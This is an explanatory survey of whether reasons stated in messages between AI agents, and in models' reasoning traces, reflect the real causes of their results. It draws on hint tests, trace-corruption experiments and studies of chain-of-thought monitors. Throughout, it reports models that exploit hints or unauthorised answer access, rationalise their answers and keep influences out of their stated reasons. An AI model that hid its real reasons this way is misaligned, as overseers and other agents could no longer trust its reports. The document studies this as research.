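# Whether messages between AI agents show why the agents acted as they did

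## Handoff messages and what it means for one to be faithful

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and pass their results to one another, usually in ordinary written language. Organisations are starting to use such systems for office work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a human-resources agent that processes a new hire and has to coordinate with IT agents that set up access and finance agents that set up payroll. A handoff message is the text that one agent, the sender, passes to another, the receiver, when it delegates, returns or transfers work. Many handoff messages give a reason for the result they carry. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether that reason is what led the sender to its result or a believable account produced afterwards.

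An agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text) running in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) break the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before starting again. A layer of software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text for the model to read. On their definition, a single prompt with a single reply does not count as an agent because there is no loop. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. Similarly, the "reason" for an agent's result is whatever in its input and computation led to that output, which implies nothing about understanding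 or intent.

In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns parts of the work to others, the subagents. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools that take a defined prompt and return a defined response, but they have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

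### One handoff, step by step

In this invented example, an orchestrator is fitting out a company's new office and assigns a purchasing subagent to buy forty laptops.

The subagent starts with two texts. One is a prompt from the orchestrator, with instructions to read three quotes, pick a supplier and report the choice with a reason. The other is the system prompt, which somebody at the company wrote when setting the subagent up. It contains standing instructions, including the line "favour supplier A". The line may be innocent (perhaps the company has a long-term contract with A), but it has never been in the orchestrator's context.

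The subagent then calls its tools to request three files, and the harness returns their contents. Supplier A charges $41,000 and gives a three-year warranty, supplier B charges $38,000 and gives two years, and supplier C charges $39,500 and gives one. The software records each call and result in a tool log, which the subagent does not write.

Before it answers, the model may write out some working, such as a comparison of the prices or a remark on the warranties, and this may or may not mention the instruction. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model computes with activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, and the trace is text produced by that computation rather than the decision process itself.

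Finally, the subagent sends the orchestrator the message "A, because of its warranty." The orchestrator places the order or shows the recommendation to a person. The subagent's private context is everything it read or wrote that the message leaves out (the system prompt, the quotes, and the trace).

### What crosses the boundary in three designs

How much stays private depends on the software, and developers have built the boundary in quite different places.

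Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, has one of the narrowest boundaries between agents. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a design in which each subagent runs in its own conversation and returns only its final message to the parent agent. Its intermediate tool calls and their results stay in that conversation. An ordinary subagent starts with its own system prompt, the prompt from its parent, the definitions of its tools and, normally, a file of project instructions, but it does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or system prompt. A "fork" is an exception because it starts with a copy of the conversation so far, though it too returns only its final message. Subagents are meant to save space in the main conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends using one for any side task that would flood that conversation with search results,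 logs or file contents that nobody will need again.

In the purchasing case, the orchestrator would receive five words. A person at the end of the chain might not receive even those, because the parent agent may summarise a subagent's report in its own reply, and because subagents can start their own subagents, by default down to three layers. Anthropic's software scans each final message before the parent reads it, looking for text that imitates system tags or the start of a new conversational turn, and for mentions of permission settings. It neutralises the imitations and sometimes adds a warning line, but never removes or rewords the subagent's text. This protects the parent against disguised instructions, but doesn't check whether a stated reason is the real one.

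A person may still be able to read the private context that the design hides from the orchestrator. Claude Code stores subagent transcripts in separate files, and a developer's program can pick out messages from inside a subagent while it runs.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, takes nearly the opposite approach. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a transfer as a tool the model can call, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". The new agent takes over the conversation and by default sees all of its previous history. Developers can filter that history, and one ready-made filter removes every tool call, so the new agent sees what the earlier agent wrote without the evidence behind it. Even the unfiltered history omits the earlier agent's instructions, because they are part of that agent's definition and not a turn in the conversation. A full-history handoff would therefore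 show the next agent the three laptop quotes but not the line about supplier A.

In an example from the same guide, a developer who wants to know why an agent passed a case to an "escalation agent" can require the model to fill in a field named "reason" when it makes the transfer, and can log the result. The software checks that the field holds text, but nothing in the mechanism ensures that the text states what caused the transfer.

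A single framework can support both of these designs and variations between them. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* also describes an "agents as tools" pattern, in which a manager agent keeps control of the reply and calls specialists for bounded jobs, much as a Claude Code parent does. Inspect, the framework that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains for testing models, also supports handoffs, and UK AISI's *Multi Agent* shows a one-line filter that cuts a returning agent's history down to its last message.

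A person cannot always read what one agent sent another. In OpenAI's newer hosted service, still in beta, a root agent creates subagents with separate contexts, and each subagent's final answer goes straight to its parent. The items that carry messages between agents reach the developer's application in encrypted form, so the developer can see which agent wrote to which, but not what they wrote. The service also does not support summaries of the models' reasoning. The sample code does print text that subagents stream while they work, so the developer can read some of their output.

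The third design assumes that agents may have different owners. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents an open standard that lets agents from different vendors collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the agents as "potentially opaque" and makes it a goal that they exchange information without access to each other's internal state. Hidden context is a by-product of saving space in Claude Code, but it is part of A2A's appeal, since a supplier's sales agent could hardly deal with a customer's purchasing agent if each had to reveal its instructions to the other. It also makes the agents' work harder to inspect. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that once several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, each can no longer reach the whole system on its own. The tool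 log needed to settle a dispute may be on another company's servers.

### Three kinds of claim in one message

Suppose the purchasing subagent had written a longer message: "I read the quotes from A, B and C. A has the longest warranty, at three years. I chose A because of its warranty." The first sentence is an action report, a claim about what the sender did, and anyone with the tool log can verify that the subagent opened three files. The second is a claim about the world, and anyone with the quotes can verify the length of the warranties. The third is a stated reason. Neither the log nor the quotes are enough to verify it, because it concerns how the subagent got from the files to the choice.

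Work on secure messaging shows how easily these claims are confused. *PCM* (2026), a proposal for "proof-carrying messages", gives the example of one agent asking another to refund $120 on an order. A digital signature proves who sent the request but doesn't support the claims inside, since the sender is the party whose word is in doubt. The proposal therefore routes the agent's tool calls through a signing service that the agent cannot control, so that the receiver can compare a claim with an independent record. This is still hard to get right, partly because agents choose the names of their own calls and a record can seem to prove more than it does. The method helps mostly with action reports and with facts about the world that a tool has returned. A signed entry for each of the three quotes would not reveal the purchasing subagent's motive.

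Leaving out evidence is a different fault from giving the wrong reason. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) sorts communication failures between agents by three requirements: the message format has to preserve the information that the joint answer depends on, the sender has to select and send the relevant evidence, and the receiver has to use it correctly. By that standard, "A, because of its warranty" is a poor message because it omits the prices, and an orchestrator that knew A cost $3,000 more than B might reconsider. The subagent could fix this by including all three quotes word for word. The orchestrator would then have all the evidence about the laptops, but the stated reason could still be wrong.

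### Faithful, plausible and accurate

The standard terms for this problem, plausibility and faithfulness, are older than language-model agents. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers working on explanations of language-processing models' predictions kept confusing the two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In their example, one component of a system makes the decision and another, trained on explanations that humans wrote, produces the text. This training pushes the text towards what people find convincing but doesn't guarantee that it matches the decision. They thought the confusion was dangerous, and that the worst case may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that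 a defendant will reoffend and believes that it reflects the model's reasoning.

In a handoff message, a stated reason is faithful if it names the factors that drove the result, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Messages also state facts, and a factual claim is accurate if it is true. A rationalisation is a plausible reason given for a result that had a different cause. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and their rationales for using tools may be justifications after the fact.

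In the laptop example, if the instruction decided the choice, then with the line about supplier A deleted, the same subagent would read the same quotes and pick B, the cheapest. The message would then be unfaithful, even though it is accurate, since A does have the longest warranty, and plausible, since sensible buyers pay extra for warranties. The reason would be faithful if the subagent would have picked A without the instruction, and would have dropped A had its warranty lasted only a year. The message, the quotes and the tool log are identical in both cases. A faithful reason can also rest on an error. If B's quote offered a five-year warranty on a second page that the subagent overlooked, "because of its warranty" could still give the real cause of the choice, even though the subagent was wrong about the warranties.

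Careful reading therefore cannot test whether a message is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human raters measure plausibility instead. Checking whether the model reached the right answer does not help either, since a method of explanation should work just as well on the model's mistakes.

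Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in its input as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. For the same reason, if an orchestrator performs better when its subagents give reasons, that is weak evidence that the reasons are faithful, since they might simply read better when the work is good.

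A more direct approach is a counterfactual test, in which the experimenter changes one factor, runs the agent again and checks whether the result changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar test from the older literature, in which researchers erase the parts of the input that an explanation marks as most important and expect the decision to change. For the purchasing subagent, the natural factors to change are the line in its system prompt and the length of A's warranty. The orchestrator cannot easily change either, because it has seen only the message.

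Real cases will often fall between the two versions of the laptop story. The instruction might have ruled out C, and the warranty might then have led the agent to choose A over B. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They considered strict faithfulness a "unicorn" that nobody was likely to find, and proposed judging how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or over a given range of inputs. A purchasing subagent's stated reasons, for example, could be reliable enough to use when it compares suppliers that its instructions don't mention, but much less reliable when A is among the bidders.

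## What is known about a single model's stated reasoning

Most of the evidence on whether stated reasons are faithful comes from single models answering exam questions on their own. Researchers can control these experiments tightly because they write the whole prompt and can repeat the same question many times. They mostly study the reasoning trace, which a handoff message usually leaves out, and only occasionally the answer that follows it. Some experiments change the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the change, while others edit the trace and check whether the answer changes.

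### Planting a hint

The hint test is a counterfactual test followed by a check of the model's reasoning trace. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The researcher then asks the same question with a hint in the prompt that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher or another model then reads the trace to see whether it mentions the hint. A trace that argues for C on its merits without mentioning the professor counts as unfaithful.

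Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put biased examples in the prompt and found that models' answers followed the bias while their traces gave other explanations. The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT is short for chain of thought) explains that if a hint changes the answer but never appears in the trace, the prompt must affect the answer in some way other than through what the trace states.

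In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Some hints were innocuous, but the more worrying ones told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The rates for these were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful traces were on average much longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Traces also tended to mention the hint less often when the question was harder.

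The team then trained models in settings that rewarded a wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to exploit these hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often rationalised the wrong answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a question asks which of four things raises the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish in its trace. Training on hard mathematics and coding problems, which should give a model more use for its trace, raised the rate of mentions at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

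### How much the rate varies

Two models are a small sample, and later work suggests that the rates depend heavily on the model, the hint and the judge. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Each hint was written into the prompt and pointed to a wrong answer. The hint moved the model to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and a judge model (Claude Sonnet 4) found that 69.7% of the traces in those cases acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference in rates between models.

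R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young gives three likely reasons. His hints were more explicit, the version of R1 he used through an online service may have changed since, and his judge applied a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgment. The higher numbers are therefore poor evidence that models have become more faithful.

Young also classified the same traces a second way, by searching for telltale words such as "professor" and then sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three judge models.

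| Hint | What the prompt contained | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | An answer key inside tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

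The professor's row has the widest gap. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half presented the professor's view as something the answer depended on. A trace can mention a factor and still give a different reason for the result, so counting mentions may overstate faithfulness.

Young compared the traces with the final answers that a user would read. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models what influenced them. Whatever the explanation, someone reading only the final answers would have learned much less than someone reading the traces.

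### When the influence arrives through a tool

Exam hints usually appear in the user's message, whereas agents collect much of their information by calling tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location of a cue matters. They wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave the model evidence of the user's leanings, for example that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

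They also set a stricter standard than the usual hint test. It was not enough for the trace to mention the preference. It had to state a decision to tailor the answer to it. From this they calculated a rate of unverbalised adoption, which is the share of all cases in which the answer followed the preference and the trace recorded no such decision:

unverbalised adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

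If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a trace that records the decision, the other 40% do not, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

In all 15 open-weight models, reasoning traces recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same text came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference, and the models' own ratings of how clear each text was did not fully explain this. Depending on the model, the rate of adopting the preference without saying so in the trace was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool.

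Instructions didn't reliably close the gap. When the system prompt told models to give the source of every relevant piece of information, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because the traces recorded the user's preferences less well. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. More reasoning effort helped consistently on OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models but not on the others.

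Gema and colleagues then asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect from a transcript whether the answer had followed a preference. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Letting it read the trace as well as the answer added 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference came from the user, but made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the trace in every condition.

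These results still do not come from agents at work. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves and collected one response per case, and automated judges scored everything. The task may also not require written reasoning, since a model can lean liberal or conservative without working anything out first.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

The hint test shows what a trace leaves out, but not whether the model used the trace to reach its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. Then they altered the traces in four ways and asked the model for its answer again.

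In the first test, the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence, starting with no trace. If the model gave the same answer wherever the cut fell, the trace made no difference to the answer. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The researchers summarised each set with the area over a curve, which shows how often the model gives the same answer as it did with the full trace as it sees more of the trace. A score of zero means that cutting the trace never changes the answer. The algebra set scored 0.44 and the easiest science set scored 0.02.

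The second test inserted a mistake into the trace and let the model continue from there. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asks what share of the population has at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%. The model evidently used the trace here, because the error in it affected the answer. This test ranked the question sets in almost the same order as the cutting test did.

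Lanham and colleagues used the other two alterations to test whether a trace might help a model for reasons other than its content. They replaced the trace with rows of dots, in case the extra computing time helped, and found no gain in accuracy. They also had a model reword the trace, in case its phrasing carried a hidden code, and accuracy barely changed.

More capable models also tended to rely less on the trace. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. This is probably because a model that can already answer a question has little need for written steps. If so, no type of task guarantees that the trace matters, because a stronger model may be able to do the same task without one.

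Lanham and colleagues had no independent view of the model's real process, so they were careful about what they concluded from their tests. If cutting the trace never changes the answer, the model reached the answer without the trace, but the trace might still describe the model's process correctly. If cutting the trace does change the answer, the trace contributed to it, but something else may have too.

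Researchers still use this approach. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same four alterations to compare languages for which models have more or less training text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps and also reads the model's internal states. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) map which earlier steps each step of a trace logically needs, then measure how far the model's predictions depend on anything else. They count such dependence as unfaithful. The model tended to be less certain about answers that were unfaithful by this measure, but those answers were not consistently more or less likely to be correct.

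### Does leaving out the hint make a trace unfaithful?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) objected to treating a trace as an explanation of the model. They estimated that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought in their models or data do this. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components at once, so any short account in words must leave things out. A trace that omits the hint could still be accurate about everything it includes.

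The researchers first ran the usual test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the traces failed it. They then applied two other tests to the failed traces. In one, they replaced the trace with three dots, and in many settings this changed the answer for more than 20% of the failed traces. In the other, they trained the model further to unlearn single steps of its reasoning, then asked it for the answer without a trace. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the testable traces contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. By these measures, many of the "unfaithful" traces reflected something the model relied on.

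Next they drew 128 samples for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. If *n* samples follow the hint and *c* of those mention it, the estimate for one question is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. For the professor hint and Google's gemma-3-4b, the average over questions came close to 0.9 at *k* = 16. This sounds reassuring, but the number can only stay level or rise as *k* grows. If every trace had the same modest 13% chance of mentioning the hint, about nine in ten batches of sixteen would contain a mention. Someone who receives a single trace would usually still miss it. Zaman and Srivastava's better argument is that the curves differed by hint. On the small models, extra samples barely helped when the hint was an answer key in tags or a pattern of black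 squares, which suggests that models can put some influences into words much more readily than others.

Their most interesting experiment separates two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let *x* be the question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint, let *c* be the trace written without the hint and *c*ₕ the one written with it, and let *p* be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Averaged over questions,

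direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out but giving the model the trace it wrote under the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero on all three small models, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. The traces therefore passed on some of the hint's influence and were not purely an afterthought. Part of this effect may be trivial, because traces tend to name their answer near the end, and reading "the answer is C" would push any model towards C.

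Even on the most favourable reading, this result makes the trace only a partial explanation of the answer. A hint can lead a model to write an argument for C, which then helps to produce C. The written reasons are real causes of the answer, but a reader would still not learn that the hint prompted them. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, only that failing to mention a hint is not enough to prove a trace unfaithful. They also report that their automated judge was poor at recognising mentions of the hint, although their findings held when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

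### When the work needs a trace

A different objection is that the hints in these tests are too easy. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its stated reasoning. Chen and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next piece of text, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence without writing. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to write some of them out.

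METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck, with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. They kept only the problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. They wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One was a record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Another was an email exchange that gave it as the solution to a brainteaser plus four.

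For each hint, they estimated how likely the model was to work it out without written reasoning. They called a hint trivial if the chance was at least 99%, and counted it as needing written reasoning if the chance was at most 1%. All three hints they copied from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model they tested.

The researchers count a trace as faithful in a relaxed sense if it shows the steps or mentions the hint. Among 21,272 runs with hints that required a trace, they found only three in which the trace plausibly did neither. In their example, the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then works on 16 plus 7. This trace meets the relaxed standard because it includes the whole calculation, but not the strict one, because the hint did not come from a dream. By the strict standard, traces were not reliably faithful even with difficult hints.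 The relaxed standard is useful for catching a model working towards something harmful, but less useful to an orchestrator checking where a subagent's recommendation came from.

METR also built a detector, using OpenAI's o3, that read the problem, the trace and the answer but not the prompt. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well with trivial hints. The detector performed far better than the monitor in Gema and colleagues' study, probably because the tasks differed. A correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if the trace contains no derivation, whereas a moderately conservative opinion on a county vote looks normal whatever produced it. Choosing a laptop supplier is more like giving an opinion on the vote than solving a very hard problem.

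Another weakness of METR's result is that the prompt might have made models mention the hints more, which the researchers worried about. They wrote this rather unnatural prompt to make models use the hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Other hint tests also have the problem of models ignoring the hints. The LessWrong post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that the tests are not obsolete, but it quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models, which made the tests less informative.

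Emmons and colleagues supported the same general argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The title of a later paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), directly challenges it.

Anthropic found that traces mention hints less often on harder questions. This is compatible with METR's finding because Anthropic varied the difficulty of the question, while METR varied the difficulty of the hint. When a question is hard and its hint is easy, a model has good reason to use the hint but no need to write about it. A hard hint has to be worked out, so the reasoning about it appears in the trace.

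### Reasoning that computes and reasoning that explains

The results of the two tests are compatible because a trace can serve two purposes. In some cases the model needs the written steps to reach its result, as with the algebra problems, and changing a step changes the answer. In others the model has already settled on the result when it starts to write, and the trace is only an argument for it. Lanham and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. An agent might produce it when it settles on an answer after reading other agents' conclusions and only then writes out its reasons. Post-hoc reasoning can be true, but the process doesn't guarantee that it is.

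The purchasing subagent's instruction to favour supplier A works like a trivial hint. The model can follow it without writing any reasoning, so its trace could well discuss warranties instead, and would then be weak evidence of why it chose A. If the instruction had been to choose the supplier with the lowest cost over three years, including out-of-warranty repairs and interest on the purchase, the model would probably have to write out the sums. A reader could then see why A came first and test that explanation by changing a figure.

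Most real decisions will mix the two. A subagent that leans towards A from the start might choose to count repair costs, where A's long warranty helps, and leave out the purchase price, where B is cheaper, and then do the arithmetic honestly. Every number in the trace would affect the result, and a reader could check them all without learning why the price was missing.

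## Which of those findings carry over to messages between agents

Few experiments have directly tested whether the reasons stated in handoff messages are faithful, so doubts about them rest mostly on an analogy with reasoning traces. The argument has three premises. Models' traces often omit factors that changed their answers. The same models write handoff messages, also one token at a time. Nothing about a handoff makes a model disclose more than it does in its trace. If all three are true, the reasons stated in handoff messages are often unfaithful too.

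*Verify Before You Commit* applies the conclusion to agents but cites Barez and colleagues' paper on chains of thought, so it relies on this analogy.

### How far the premises hold

The hint tests support the first premise, though METR's results suggested that when a model needs its trace to reach the answer, the relevant reasoning shows up there. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* argues that a model may still take a particular factor into account without writing about it, even when it has to write to reach an answer. In the paper's example, a model diagnosing a patient has to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but the patient's age can then change the diagnosis without appearing in the trace.

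To find such cases, the researchers kept only questions on which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without a trace. The trace could not then be an argument for an answer the model already had. They ran each case with and without one attribute of the patient. If the model gives the correct diagnosis with probability *p*₁ when the attribute is present and *p*₀ when it is absent, then at least

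(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of its correct answers owe something to the attribute. With probabilities of 50% and 40%, for example, the share is at least a fifth. On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace, and another clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never said so. The method measures groups of answers and cannot tell which individual diagnosis depended on the patient's sex, but it extends the first premise to work that a model cannot do in its head.

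For the second premise, the most useful evidence comes from agents playing poker. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, checked whether agents' actions matched the decisions they announced, and whether those decisions followed from their reasons. The actions nearly always matched. When agents announced the decision on a labelled line, the mismatch was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. (Software that guessed Haiku's decision from its free text reported 26%, mainly because players mention several options before choosing one.)

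The stated reasons were less reliable. In a separate run, Haiku wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the odds the pot offered, the rule it was using and its decision. In about a third of the errors that Wang could classify, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision contradicted them. All but one of these 218 decisions were too cautious. In one hand, the stated rule required a raise, but Haiku only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced such contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

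These agents wrote for the game software, not for one another, but the result suggests that an agent's announced conclusion predicts its actions better than its stated reasons explain them. Wang's check also catches only reasons that fail to support the decision, so "A, because of its warranty" would pass even if the warranty had no effect on the choice.

The third premise is the hardest to defend by analogy, because a handoff message differs from a trace in when the agent writes it, how much it leaves out, how training affects it and who uses it.

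### Writing after the work is done

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a reasoning model's trace can act as a set of latent variables, meaning intermediate results that its later computation depends on. Difficult calculations therefore tend to be visible in traces. If the purchasing subagent writes a message after choosing a supplier, the choice cannot have depended on that message, so even a hard task does not force the subagent to include its real reason. But if an agent decides while writing the message, the message serves the same function as a trace.

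An agent that writes a message after acting usually still has its trace and tool results in context, so it could copy the real reason into the message. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the trace with the final answer in each of the 10,506 cases from Young's hint tests where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the trace contained a word associated with the hint and the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. When the trace contained such a word, the answer had none 63% of the time.

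The share of cases in which only the trace mentioned the hint varied widely between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, although answers that were cut short may have raised the second figure slightly. Young's keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to turn up by chance in a long trace than in a short answer, so the true gap between traces and answers may be smaller. An orchestrator that asked an agent for the basis of its recommendation might also get a fuller explanation than these exam answers gave.

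Even with these reservations, writing a message after the fact probably makes it more likely to be unfaithful. The agent no longer needs to write down its real reason, and the models Young tested often failed to repeat the real reason even when they had already written it.

### Fitting the work into a short message

A subagent may read three long quotes, write pages of working and send five words. Some loss is unavoidable because a model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calculates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits of information, and estimates that the internal state behind it holds a thousand to ten thousand times as much.

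Compression forces the sender to leave things out, so no message can be complete. But it doesn't explain why a message would name the wrong factor, since "A, because my instructions favour it" is hardly longer than "A, because of its warranty". Whether the message is faithful depends on what the sender chooses to include.

Short messages tend to leave out the sender's doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sender can produce the same message from many different internal states. A subagent may send "A" whether it found supplier A clearly better than supplier B or found the two almost equal, and the orchestrator would treat both recommendations alike. The researchers tested part of this idea on a small model, Qwen-1.5B. They sampled several answers to each question to measure how much the answers disagreed, then tried to predict that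 disagreement from different signals that a receiver might get. The model's activations predicted it better than its answer, a confidence score or a written description of its doubts did. At least in this model, the text did not fully convey the internal uncertainty.

A longer message can reduce the harm to task performance. In the mathematical model of *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), an agent that starts from a summary may fail more often than one that starts from the sender's full workspace, but this difference disappears if the summary contains everything useful in the workspace. Real summaries often leave out useful information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a loss for all six models tested when agents had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves.

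A message that contains enough information for the task, such as one with all three quotes in full, could still give a false reason for what the agent did. So although compressing a message always leaves something out, it does not make a false reason any more likely than a true one.

### Training on what looks good

Developers can grade a model's output without grading its trace. A handoff message is an output, so grading may influence the message but not the trace. If graders prefer a sensible commercial reason to "my instructions told me to", training will favour the commercial reason whether or not it is true.

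Some evidence suggests that training can make reasoning more persuasive without making it more honest. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used a small model to judge whether responses violated a written set of principles. The judge sometimes flagged a violation when given only the final answer but approved the same response when also given the reasoning. This became more common over the course of training in every task tested. The experiment used reasoning traces and a fairly weak judge, so it shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how large it is in handoff messages.

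Young suggests a similar explanation for his results. A model rewarded only for its final answers may learn to keep the hint in its trace, where it is useful, and leave it out of the answer, where it might look suspicious. His data fit this hypothesis only in part. As expected, models left out the hint more often when it came from unauthorised access (62.7% of cases) than when it came from a professor (38.7%). But they left it out most often (72.2%) when it was their own supposed earlier answer, which there is little reason to hide.

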